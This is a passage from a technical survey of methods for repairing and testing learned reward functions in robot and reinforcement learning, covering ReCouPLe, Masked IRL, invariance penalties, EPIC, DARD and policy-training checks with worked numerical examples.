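In an example with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), a person prefers execution A, with φ = (1, 3), to execution B, with φ = (1, 1). The total rewards are 3.0 and 1.4, so an ordinary preference model already predicts the label fairly well. But r_reason is 0.6 for both, so A's whole lead comes from r_rest, which is 2.4 for A and 0.8 for B. ReCouPLe therefore gives A only a 50 percent chance of being preferred and adds a penalty of (2.4 − 0.8)², or 2.56. If training changes A's φ to (3, 1), the penalty disappears and A leads by 1.2, all of it from r_reason.

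A looser version requires only that the difference in r_reason exceed the difference in r_rest. Both versions include a term that keeps r_reason from accounting for the whole reward. When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on r_rest, accuracy after the colour swap fell from 87 to 73 percent with two training tasks, although accuracy on the familiar colours stayed at 98 percent.

Nothing in these formulas forces the direction ψ to mean size. The network learns φ freely, so in a task where the larger cube is always red, it could encode redness in that direction and still satisfy every term. Training on several tasks makes this less likely. The larger cube is red when the robot picks it up or pulls it and blue when the robot places or pushes it, but the reason stays the same. One rule based on size therefore explains all the preferences, while a rule based on colour would have to change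 with the task. Every model that used reasons was trained on at least two tasks with opposite colours, so the experiments can't show how well reasons would work without that variation.

### Accuracy after the swap

The effect is clearest with camera images. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly, averaged over three seeds, after Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours. A model with "reasons as an extra target" learns to predict preferences from the reason as well as the instruction, but does not split the reward.

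| Training | Pick up (two tasks) | Push (two tasks) | Pick up (four tasks) | Pull (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 16.7 | 61.0 | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| Tasks together, no reasons | 16.7 | 67.3 | 53.3 | 58.7 |
| Reasons as an extra target | 29.0 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 70.7 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 98.0 |

An accuracy of 5.3 percent is much worse than guessing and shows that the reward followed colour almost every time. Training on four tasks together raised accuracy to 58.7 percent without any reasons, so a good part of the correction came from the varied tasks. Most of the remaining correction came from reasons, provided the method also kept the rest of the reward from explaining the preference.

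When the inputs were lists of numbers that included each cube's size and colour, the gains were smaller. With two tasks, accuracy on the picking-up task rose from 60.0 percent without reasons to 82.0 percent with ReCouPLe. With four tasks, accuracy on the pulling task fell from 90.7 to 86.0 percent. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards still succeeded more often after the swap than those trained on the other multi-task rewards.

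Another test used the colour of the floor as the planted cue. In a pushing task, the better executions always had a blue background and the worse ones a grey one, and a second task with a wall in the way reversed the colours. When the colours were swapped, models trained on each task separately ranked only 23.3 and 11.3 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.3 and 90.0 percent for the looser version of ReCouPLe. The strict version did slightly worse here. The executions differed in several relevant ways at once, and a penalty on everything outside the stated reason also suppresses legitimate differences.

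People need not explain every choice. In the experiment with numerical inputs, accuracy on the picking-up task was 78.3 percent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Adding comparisons helped less when they came without reasons. Going from 200 to 2,000 per task raised accuracy from 57.3 to 69.3 percent without reasons and from 73.3 to 91.3 percent with them.

All the reasons were synthetic. In the cube tasks, every comparison had the same correct reason. In the floor experiment, a program drew reasons from the components of the true reward, favouring those that contributed most to the difference. Real people may give a vague reason or leave out the one that mattered. Hwang and colleagues mention the cost and noise of real reasons as limitations, along with the lack of tests on physical robots.

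### Instructions that mark irrelevant inputs

*Masked IRL* obtains similar information without asking for a reason each time. It learns from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the robot's inputs, then marks which inputs matter. Training adds random noise to each unmarked input in turn and penalizes any change in the reward:

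penalty = average of |r(state with one irrelevant input changed) − r(state)|

In the cup-stacking example, the learned reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the number of cups placed and x₂ is the number of gripper openings. If the language model marks only the cups as relevant, adding noise ε to x₂ changes the reward by w₂ε. With ε uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 0.5 at the weights (1, 1) and 0 at (2, 0). Both sets of weights fit the recordings equally well, so even a small penalty can determine which is learned. No recording shows the number of gripper openings changing by itself, but a program can still compute the reward for such an input. Changing one input alone is easy when the inputs are named quantities. It is much less clear what to change in a camera image, where no single number represents the gripper.

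In the experiments, a robot arm carried a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the demonstrations reflected different preferences about what to approach or avoid. The reward model received 19 numbers, only some of which mattered for a given preference, and the experiments did not plant a false cue among them. In simulation, a model that received the instruction but no penalty needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the penalized model's accuracy. On a real arm, the penalized model's trajectories fell short of the best available ones by 44.8 percent less than the unpenalized model's. With perfect masks, the reduction was 59.4 percent, so the language model's errors removed some of the benefit.

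Those errors depend on how clear the instruction is. In a smaller test with clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant input, but about a fifth of the inputs it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", 47 percent were. A wrongly marked input can remain a spurious cue. To interpret a vague instruction, a second language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the robot had made a detour around the table, it was probably meant to avoid the table. This method recovered the intended instruction 76.4 percent of the time and reduced the share of marked inputs that were irrelevant to about 30 percent.

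The language model can also make the opposite error and fail to mark a relevant input. *Masked IRL* therefore penalizes dependence on unmarked inputs instead of deleting them. Deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, because the reward model could not recover a relevant input once it was deleted.

### Features that work equally well in every source

When nobody can specify which features matter, differences between experts' recordings may help identify them. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) keep each expert's recordings separate instead of pooling them. They assume that the experts share a goal but have personal habits. A feature connected to the goal should then identify good behaviour equally well in every expert's recordings, while a habit should do so only in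 some.

Their penalty comes from *invariant risk minimization*, a method for ordinary classifiers. When the learner is a discriminator, its training loss becomes

total loss = sum over sources of [loss in the source + λ · (slope in the source)²]

The slope is the rate at which the loss in that source changes as the discriminator's log-odds are multiplied by a scale factor, measured where the factor equals 1. If the slope is zero in every source, the discriminator is neither too confident nor too cautious in any of them. A discriminator that relies on one expert's habit will be too cautious about that expert and too confident about the others, so the slope for that expert will have the opposite sign to the slopes for the others.

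In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the penalty is the squared difference between the average features in one source and the expected features under the model. The ordinary method removes this difference only for the pooled data, so an expert with many recordings dominates the result.

Ovinnikov and colleagues planted such habits in a gridworld. Three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, and some groups had far more recordings than others. The ordinary reward overfitted the recorded routes, even with a penalty on large weights. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward accounted for the different routes. In a second gridworld, five groups crossed from left to right, and the reward learned with the invariance penalty increased in their shared direction. Both comparisons use maps of the learned rewards rather than measured success rates.

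They then learned rewards for simulated walking robots by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, changed the robots' mass, and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. The table gives the average true return. The smoothness penalty limits how sharply the reward can change with its input and does not use the separate sources.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
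|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty clearly beats no penalty, but in Hopper and HalfCheetah the smoothness penalty does about as well, so much of the gain there may come from regularization in general. The researchers chose λ separately for each robot, and they say the main limitation is that λ depends on the data and environment. To vary the demonstrations, they added random noise to a trained policy's actions, which is a weak substitute for using experts with different habits.

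*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* presents the earlier version of the method, which applied the penalty while the policy and discriminator trained together. Its results are mixed. In a navigation task, each expert passed through a different intermediate point on the way to the target. The penalty beat ordinary training in 16 of the 32 combinations of algorithm, λ and number of discriminator updates, although the paper describes the penalty's effect as consistently positive. On walking robots, the penalty usually helped, sometimes by a lot. The later paper found no significant effect during joint training and reports a benefit only when new policies train on the finished reward.

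### A lamp in two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories supply recordings of a robot putting cups on a shelf. In both sets, a discriminator that checks only whether a cup is on the shelf tells expert frames from agent frames 75 percent of the time. The experts tend to work under a brighter lamp, so a discriminator that checks only brightness is right 90 percent of the time on the first laboratory's recordings and 80 percent on the second's.

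Brightness is right 85 percent of the time in the pooled data, so it looks like the better feature. A discriminator that relies on it with 85 percent confidence is underconfident in the first laboratory and overconfident in the second. The slopes are about −0.09 and +0.09, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A discriminator that relies on the cup has 75 percent confidence, which is correct in both laboratories, so its penalty is zero.

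The ordinary losses, summed over the two laboratories, are 0.85 for brightness and 1.12 for the cup. Because the penalty for brightness is small, λ has to exceed about 20 before the method selects the cup, assuming that the discriminator uses only one of the two features. At λ = 1, the method would still select brightness. The right λ depends on how much the cue's reliability varies, which a developer usually doesn't know.

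If brightness is instead right 90 percent of the time in both laboratories, one confidence level suits both, so both slopes are zero and the penalty disappears. Brightness has a loss of 0.65 and the cup still has 1.12, so the discriminator relies on the lamp's brightness at every value of λ. Adding a hundred more laboratories with the same lamp would not change this. The penalty favours features whose relation to the label is stable across laboratories, so it cannot separate the goal from a cue that accompanies good behaviour equally often in all of them.

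The penalty can also discourage the use of a relevant feature if some experts' recordings show it less consistently than others, which makes it look unstable. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind can be overly conservative.

### The information each repair adds

No study has compared these repairs on the same task, so we can compare their requirements but not rank them by score.

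| Repair | What it adds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| IMPEC | Labels for the most informative executions | Recordings in which the cue and the goal differ |
| ReCouPLe | Reasons for some of the preferences | Accurate reasons and, in the experiments, tasks with opposite cues |
| *Masked IRL* | A list of relevant inputs for each instruction | Inputs that a program can name and change one at a time |
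| Invariance penalty | A record of which source each demonstration came from | A cue that is more reliable in some sources than in others |

Other repairs also add information. TRAIL's constraining sets add a designer's judgement about which frames are irrelevant. Rewound videos and recorded failures add examples in which time passes without progress.

When the cue never varies, some such addition is unavoidable. For example, two workshops might use the cup-stacking robot, one to put cups on the shelf and the other to test the gripper by having it open as often as possible. Every recording shows one opening per cup, so people in both workshops produce the same labels. A learning algorithm that receives only these data will return the same reward for both workshops, and so will be wrong for at least one of them.

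The algorithm may still be right in one of them, because networks learn some features more readily than others. Hwang and colleagues' pulling task shows that this tendency is unreliable. After the colours were swapped, a standard preference model trained on that task alone was right 86.7 percent of the time when given size and colour as numbers, but 5.3 percent of the time when given camera images. The two experiments also differed in the number and length of the executions, but colour matched size perfectly in both training sets.

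The choice of repair therefore depends on what is available. New labels require no theory of what went wrong, and IMPEC can find a useful exception without anyone naming the cue. Reasons and masks work without exceptions, but someone has to know what matters, and any mistake in that judgement carries over to the reward. Using separate sources requires the least human input but gives the weakest guarantee. For instance, elapsed time rises with progress in smooth demonstrations from every laboratory, so an invariance penalty would do little to stop the reward from relying on it.

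## Tests that reveal a misidentified reward

Developers need to know that a reward is faulty before they can repair it, and high held-out accuracy is little help in finding out. Other tests are more informative, and they take anywhere from an hour of programming to the training of many policies. Most of the quick tests find only cues that someone already suspects. Training a policy can expose an error nobody thought of, but only if the policy happens to exploit it.

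### Shortcut controls

A *shortcut control* is a predictor that reads only a suspected cue, such as the length of an answer. The developer scores it on the same test as the reward model. The comparison requires test data and a way to measure the cue, but no access to the model's internals. If the control does about as well as the model, a high score on that test is no evidence that the model measures the goal. For example, the elapsed-time control achieved a perfect value-order correlation, which showed that the test was weak.

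The developer can test the model itself by checking its accuracy on the examples that the control gets wrong. Suppose the control, "prefer the longer answer", is right on 900 of 1,000 pairs, and two reward models are each right on 950. The first model gets all 900 of those pairs right and 50 of the other 100, while the second gets 870 and 80. Their overall accuracy is the same, but the first model does no better than chance when the longer answer is worse.

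This second step is impossible for the cup-stacking robot, because a control that counts gripper openings is never wrong. That is a reason for the developer not to collect more of the same kind of data.

Researchers can also test a learning algorithm, with similarly little effort, before using it on a real task. Freire and colleagues' DERAIL includes a task called NoisyObs, in which an agent must reach the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. The agent observes its two coordinates and 20 random numbers. The Stable Baselines version of GAIL scored significantly lower on this task than the other two versions, so it was apparently worse at picking out the relevant inputs. But the random numbers don't accompany success, so an algorithm can pass this test and still credit a cue that does.

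### Changing one feature at a time

The next test is an intervention in which the developer changes only the suspected cue in a recorded execution and recomputes the reward. This requires a reward model that accepts edited inputs and a person who can judge whether the edit should change the reward. If the cue is a named number, the developer can easily overwrite it. For images, a simulator can move an object and render the scene again, and for text, a language model can produce edited answer pairs. The developer can also apply this idea to a whole training run, for example by starting a robot's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations.

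The starting point of the edit matters. The table gives three rewards for the cup-stacking robot, where x₁ is the number of cups placed and x₂ is the number of times the gripper opens.

| Reward | Neither | Cup only | Opening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, 2x₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned reward, x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned reward, 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three rewards agree on "neither" and "both", the only cases in the recordings. If the developer deletes the gripper opening from a success, x₁ + x₂ falls by 1 and 2x₁x₂ falls by 2, so 2x₁x₂ looks worse. But only x₁ + x₂ rewards the robot for opening an empty gripper. Although 2x₁x₂ wrongly gives nothing for a cup nudged onto the shelf, the robot can earn it only by placing cups. Developers should therefore edit failures as well as successes.

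Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, edited input images to work out what a learned reward was computing. An agent in a small gridworld had to reach a goal block in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. They fitted a network directly to these values on an expert's moves, which gives it better information than preferences would. When they deleted the goal block from the image, the network returned almost 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second block and the agent covered one of the two, it returned almost 0. With many blocks in view, it returned a large negative number. The network was responding to whether a goal block was visible, because in the training data the block disappeared only when the agent stood on it.

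This reward was plainly wrong, but policies trained on it in a world with two goal blocks did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. It gave about 0 for standing on a block and slightly less everywhere else, so reaching a block was still the best choice. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object. An edit can show that the reward relies on a cue, but whether this does harm depends on what the policy can do.

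Hand-made edits can also produce impossible inputs, and the reward on those may not matter. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) avoids this by comparing part of an actual run with an alternative sequence generated in the environment. A person sees both sequences and the average learned reward of each. But averages can hide errors that involve length. In Beam Rider, the idle policy earned less per step than the trained one but more in total.

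For physical robots, where editing is harder, Liang and colleagues built four contrast suites from recorded runs. Each suite specifies which of two judgements should be higher, or when a model should decline to judge, rather than a target score. The same cases can so be used to test models that return probabilities, percentages or comparisons. Real runs may differ in more than the suspected cue, so comparing them isolates the cue less cleanly than editing does.

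### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* helps when nobody yet suspects a particular cue. The simplest kind, which Tien and colleagues used, plots the reward's slope, or gradient, with respect to each input, and requires access to the network's internal calculations. For images, an *occlusion map* is often easier to read. It shows how much the reward changes when each region is blurred in turn, and requires only repeated queries. Michaud and colleagues use maps to form hypotheses and edited inputs to test them, though they note that editing takes more time.

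In the gridworld, the gradient was much larger for the image after the agent's move than for the image before it. This was suspicious because the agent covers the block when it arrives, so only the earlier image shows where the block was. In the Atari game Seaquest, the occlusion map was brightest over the score display. The reward model could detect each point from the change in the display alone. In Breakout, the ball mattered most. The score display in that game changes one step after the reward, so the model couldn't use it to predict the reward.

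A small gradient can still matter a great deal if the policy can push the feature far, as the arm in Reacher did with its joint velocity. A better measure is

possible effect ≈ size of the slope × range the policy can reach

Tien and colleagues took the ranges from a policy they had already trained. Before training, a developer can instead use physical limits, such as a motor's top speed or the maximum episode length.

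A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. If a reward jumps from 0 to 1 when a tool presses hard enough, its gradient with respect to force is zero everywhere except at the jump. A large change in force would reveal the dependence.

Conversely, a large gradient can be harmless. Adding potential-based shaping that depends on a robot's speed makes the gradient map show a strong dependence on speed, although the best policy stays the same. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore rewrite a reward as a simpler equivalent before they plot it. They found the result was often significantly easier to understand.

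Michaud and colleagues also found that these maps are poor predictors of how policies perform. Without the score display, the learned Seaquest reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 712 with the display. Hiding the display lowered the return of a policy trained on the true reward even more, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop from 712 to 540 can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

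### EPIC: comparison with a known reward

In a benchmark, the developer knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would also count harmless differences in scale and shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance that ignores these differences, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

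In the first step, they put each reward into a *canonical form* that removes shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, S and S′ are independently drawn states, and A is a randomly drawn action. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of the move from s to s′. It also lowers the average reward of moves from s by Φ(s), and the formula subtracts that average, so the two Φ(s) terms cancel. The average for moves from s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constants.

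The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores differences in scale.

The distance is easy to calculate if the cup-stacking robot makes one decision in one state, and that decision determines x₁ and x₂. Because s and s′ are the same state, the canonical form reduces to the reward minus its average, and the distance depends only on the correlation between the two rewards. The true weights are (2, 0), so the true reward is 2x₁. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently with the same variance σ², the covariance between 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ is 2σ², and their standard deviations are 2σ and √2σ. The correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the distance is 0.38.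 The table compares this distance with those for other weights and sets of transitions.

| Learned weights | x₁ and x₂ always equal | Correlation of 0.9 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| (−5, 7) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

EPIC's result depends on the transitions used to compute it. On transitions like those in the recordings, it detects no problem with any of these rewards, including one that penalizes placing a cup.

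Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward, its shortfall in true return is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability with which an optimal policy for either reward makes that transition at any step. If the coverage distribution never includes an empty gripper opening and the learned policy makes one, no finite K exists and the theorem guarantees nothing. Even with good coverage, the limit is loose. With K = 10 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 still allows a shortfall of 160 times ‖R‖, whereas a steady reward of ‖R‖ per step adds up to only 100 times ‖R‖.

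In the experiments, an agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. AIRL stands for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
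| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to pass the test despite being wrong. It equals the true reward except near one spot, far from both the start and the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. When tested on only the random or only the expert transitions, Mirage looked better than the reward fitted to preferences, but a policy trained on it failed. The mixture of expert and random moves exposed the error because the expert's moves often took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal. A developer who doesn't know where the error lies can only use broad coverage and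 hope it includes the right place.

EPIC is simpler to compute for some image-based rewards. If a reward depends only on the next state, as when a model scores each frame for how well it matches a goal, canonicalizing it only subtracts a constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore computes EPIC as a plain correlation. The test then needs only frames labelled by whether the robot has reached the goal.

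When the true reward is unknown, EPIC can still compare learned rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest that if several methods produce a large cluster of similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be correct. This is weak evidence against misidentification, since methods that learn from the same recordings can all credit the same cue. Disagreement is more informative. If two models fit the data equally well but differ widely on a broader set of transitions, the data do not determine the reward on those transitions, and human labels there would help.

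### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws states independently, it asks for the reward of moves that cannot happen, such as a robot jumping from one side of a room to the other. A learned reward has had no training on such moves, so its values there are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the independent draws with states from a model of how the environment behaves. Their distance, DARD, uses

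C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. The last term still includes some impossible moves from S′ to S″, but they stay close to realistic ones. This form also removes shaping, and the correlation step is the same as before.

On a version of the Reacher arm, a reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one fitted to a shaped version of the true reward (0.165 against 0.182, using transitions from random actions). But the policy trained on the preference-learned reward earned a return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the other, so the EPIC ranking was wrong. The DARD distances, 0.064 and 0.050, ranked the two rewards correctly. However, this small difference in distance accompanied a very large difference in return, so a DARD distance of 0.06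 does not by itself show that a reward is safe.

DARD needs a model of the environment, although learned models gave similar results in most of the tests. It works poorly when neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very short steps towards a target, because noise in the learned reward dominates the comparison. Like EPIC, it can miss errors that affect only behaviour missing from the chosen transitions. EPIC compares rewards over a wider range of moves, which can be an advantage if the environment may change after training.

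### Training a policy and inspecting it

Training a policy on the frozen reward and watching what it does takes more computation than the other tests, but no one has to name a cue in advance. If the policy fails, comparing its return under the learned reward with that of a policy trained on the true reward, as Tien and colleagues did, helps to show whether the reward or the training is at fault. A developer without the true reward can compare the policy with unseen demonstrations instead. If the policy scores higher than the demonstrations but people think it does worse, the reward is at fault.

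A policy can succeed even when the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, although the user prefers B.

The result can also depend on which policy the developer inspects. Many preference-based methods train the reward and a policy together, and the policy supplies new clips for people to compare. That policy may perform well even if a new one trained on the finished reward would not. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the reward and training randomly initialized policies on it.

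McKinney and colleagues used Half Cheetah, a simulated running animal. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds and labelled using the true reward. They varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each. As the original policy's training increased, its true return rose, but the true return of the fresh policies fell.

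The number of comparisons was the same throughout, so their content probably explains the result. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so most clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips included poor, middling and good attempts. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward fitted mostly to good running is a poor guide for an untrained policy. They did not find the same trend in a small gridworld, where longer training increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward but didn't noticeably harm policies trained from scratch.

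Failures in a larger gridworld had another source. The agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the original policy rarely visited the other, and the learned reward there was largely a guess. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did substantially better than the original, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks eliminated these failures because a false peak in one network seldom coincided with a peak in the others. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so inspecting them would not have revealed the difference. Averaging gives less protection against a cue that all five networks learn from the same data.

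In Gleave and colleagues' experiment, the policies that developed alongside the AIRL rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Fresh policies trained on the same AIRL rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

More recent work has added longer training to this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing reward, then trains new policies on the corrected reward from different random seeds. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper advises training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. That is sensible when using such a reward, but a test should train for longer, because an error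 that appears only under longer training is still an error in the reward.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

A policy can succeed even when its reward contains no information about the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. On several datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, policies trained on these wrong rewards often did significantly better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

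This happens because algorithms for fixed data are usually pessimistic, so they assign low value to anything the recordings do not cover, and because recordings tend to stop when something goes wrong. Suppose Hopper earns 1 point per step, one recording lasts the full 1,000 steps, and another ends with a fall after 200. An algorithm that assumes −2 points for each missing step would value the two recordings as follows.

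| Reward in the recordings | Full run | Fall after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, 1 per step | 1,000 | −1,400 |
| Zero | 0 | −1,600 |
| Negated, −1 per step | −1,000 | −1,800 |

The full run scores highest with every reward, so the agent learns to stay upright regardless. With a milder assumption of −0.5 per missing step, the negated reward would favour falling, which would score −600 against −1,000 for the full run. Li and colleagues likewise found that two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, performed well with wrong rewards, while another algorithm, CQL, failed almost completely on the datasets for a two-legged walker.

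Wrong rewards do more harm when the recordings leave the policy more choice of behaviour. In Half Cheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate how good the behaviour was, and wrong rewards mostly gave policies no better than plain imitation. When the recordings ranged from very poor to nearly expert, policies got worse as the reward departed further from the true one. All five algorithms still reached expert level in Half Cheetah with wrong rewards when the recordings came only from experts, because staying close to the data was enough.

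Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. They summarize the result as

estimated bias of the data = J / (J − W)

where J is the best achievable return and W is the lowest return among the policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If J is 100 and W is 90, the value is 10, and the recordings do most of the work. If W is 20, the value is 1.25, and the reward matters much more. A learned reward deserves the same comparison. If a policy trained on it succeeds in 80 percent of attempts and one trained on zeros succeeds in 75 percent, only the last 5 points are evidence for the reward. The constant reward that earned a third of expert performance on Hopper served as a similar control for agents that do act in the environment.

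### An order of testing when the true reward is unknown

No study has run these tests as a complete sequence. They are ordered below by the resources each requires, adjusted slightly for what must be known beforehand, because a saliency map can suggest which features to edit.

1. List the obvious cues, such as length, elapsed time, speed, position and colour, and score a shortcut control for each. If a control rivals the reward model, find recordings in which the cue and the goal differ before going further.
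2. Compute saliency or occlusion maps on successes and failures. Multiply each slope by the range a policy could reach, and add any surprising feature to the list.
3. Edit each listed feature separately, starting from both successes and failures. If an edit that people consider irrelevant raises the score of a failure, repair the reward and begin again.
4. Fit the reward several times, with different random seeds and different parts of the data, and compare the results by EPIC or DARD on varied transitions. Ask people to label executions from the places where the models disagree.
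5. Run the starting policy a few hundred times and label the outcomes. As in *CriticHack*, check whether any type of failure scores above the behaviour it competes with.
6. Train several fresh policies, in a simulator if possible, for longer than the planned training. Train others on zero or constant rewards as controls. People should then watch the executions with the highest learned reward, including those that count as successes, since a success can hide a harmful side effect.
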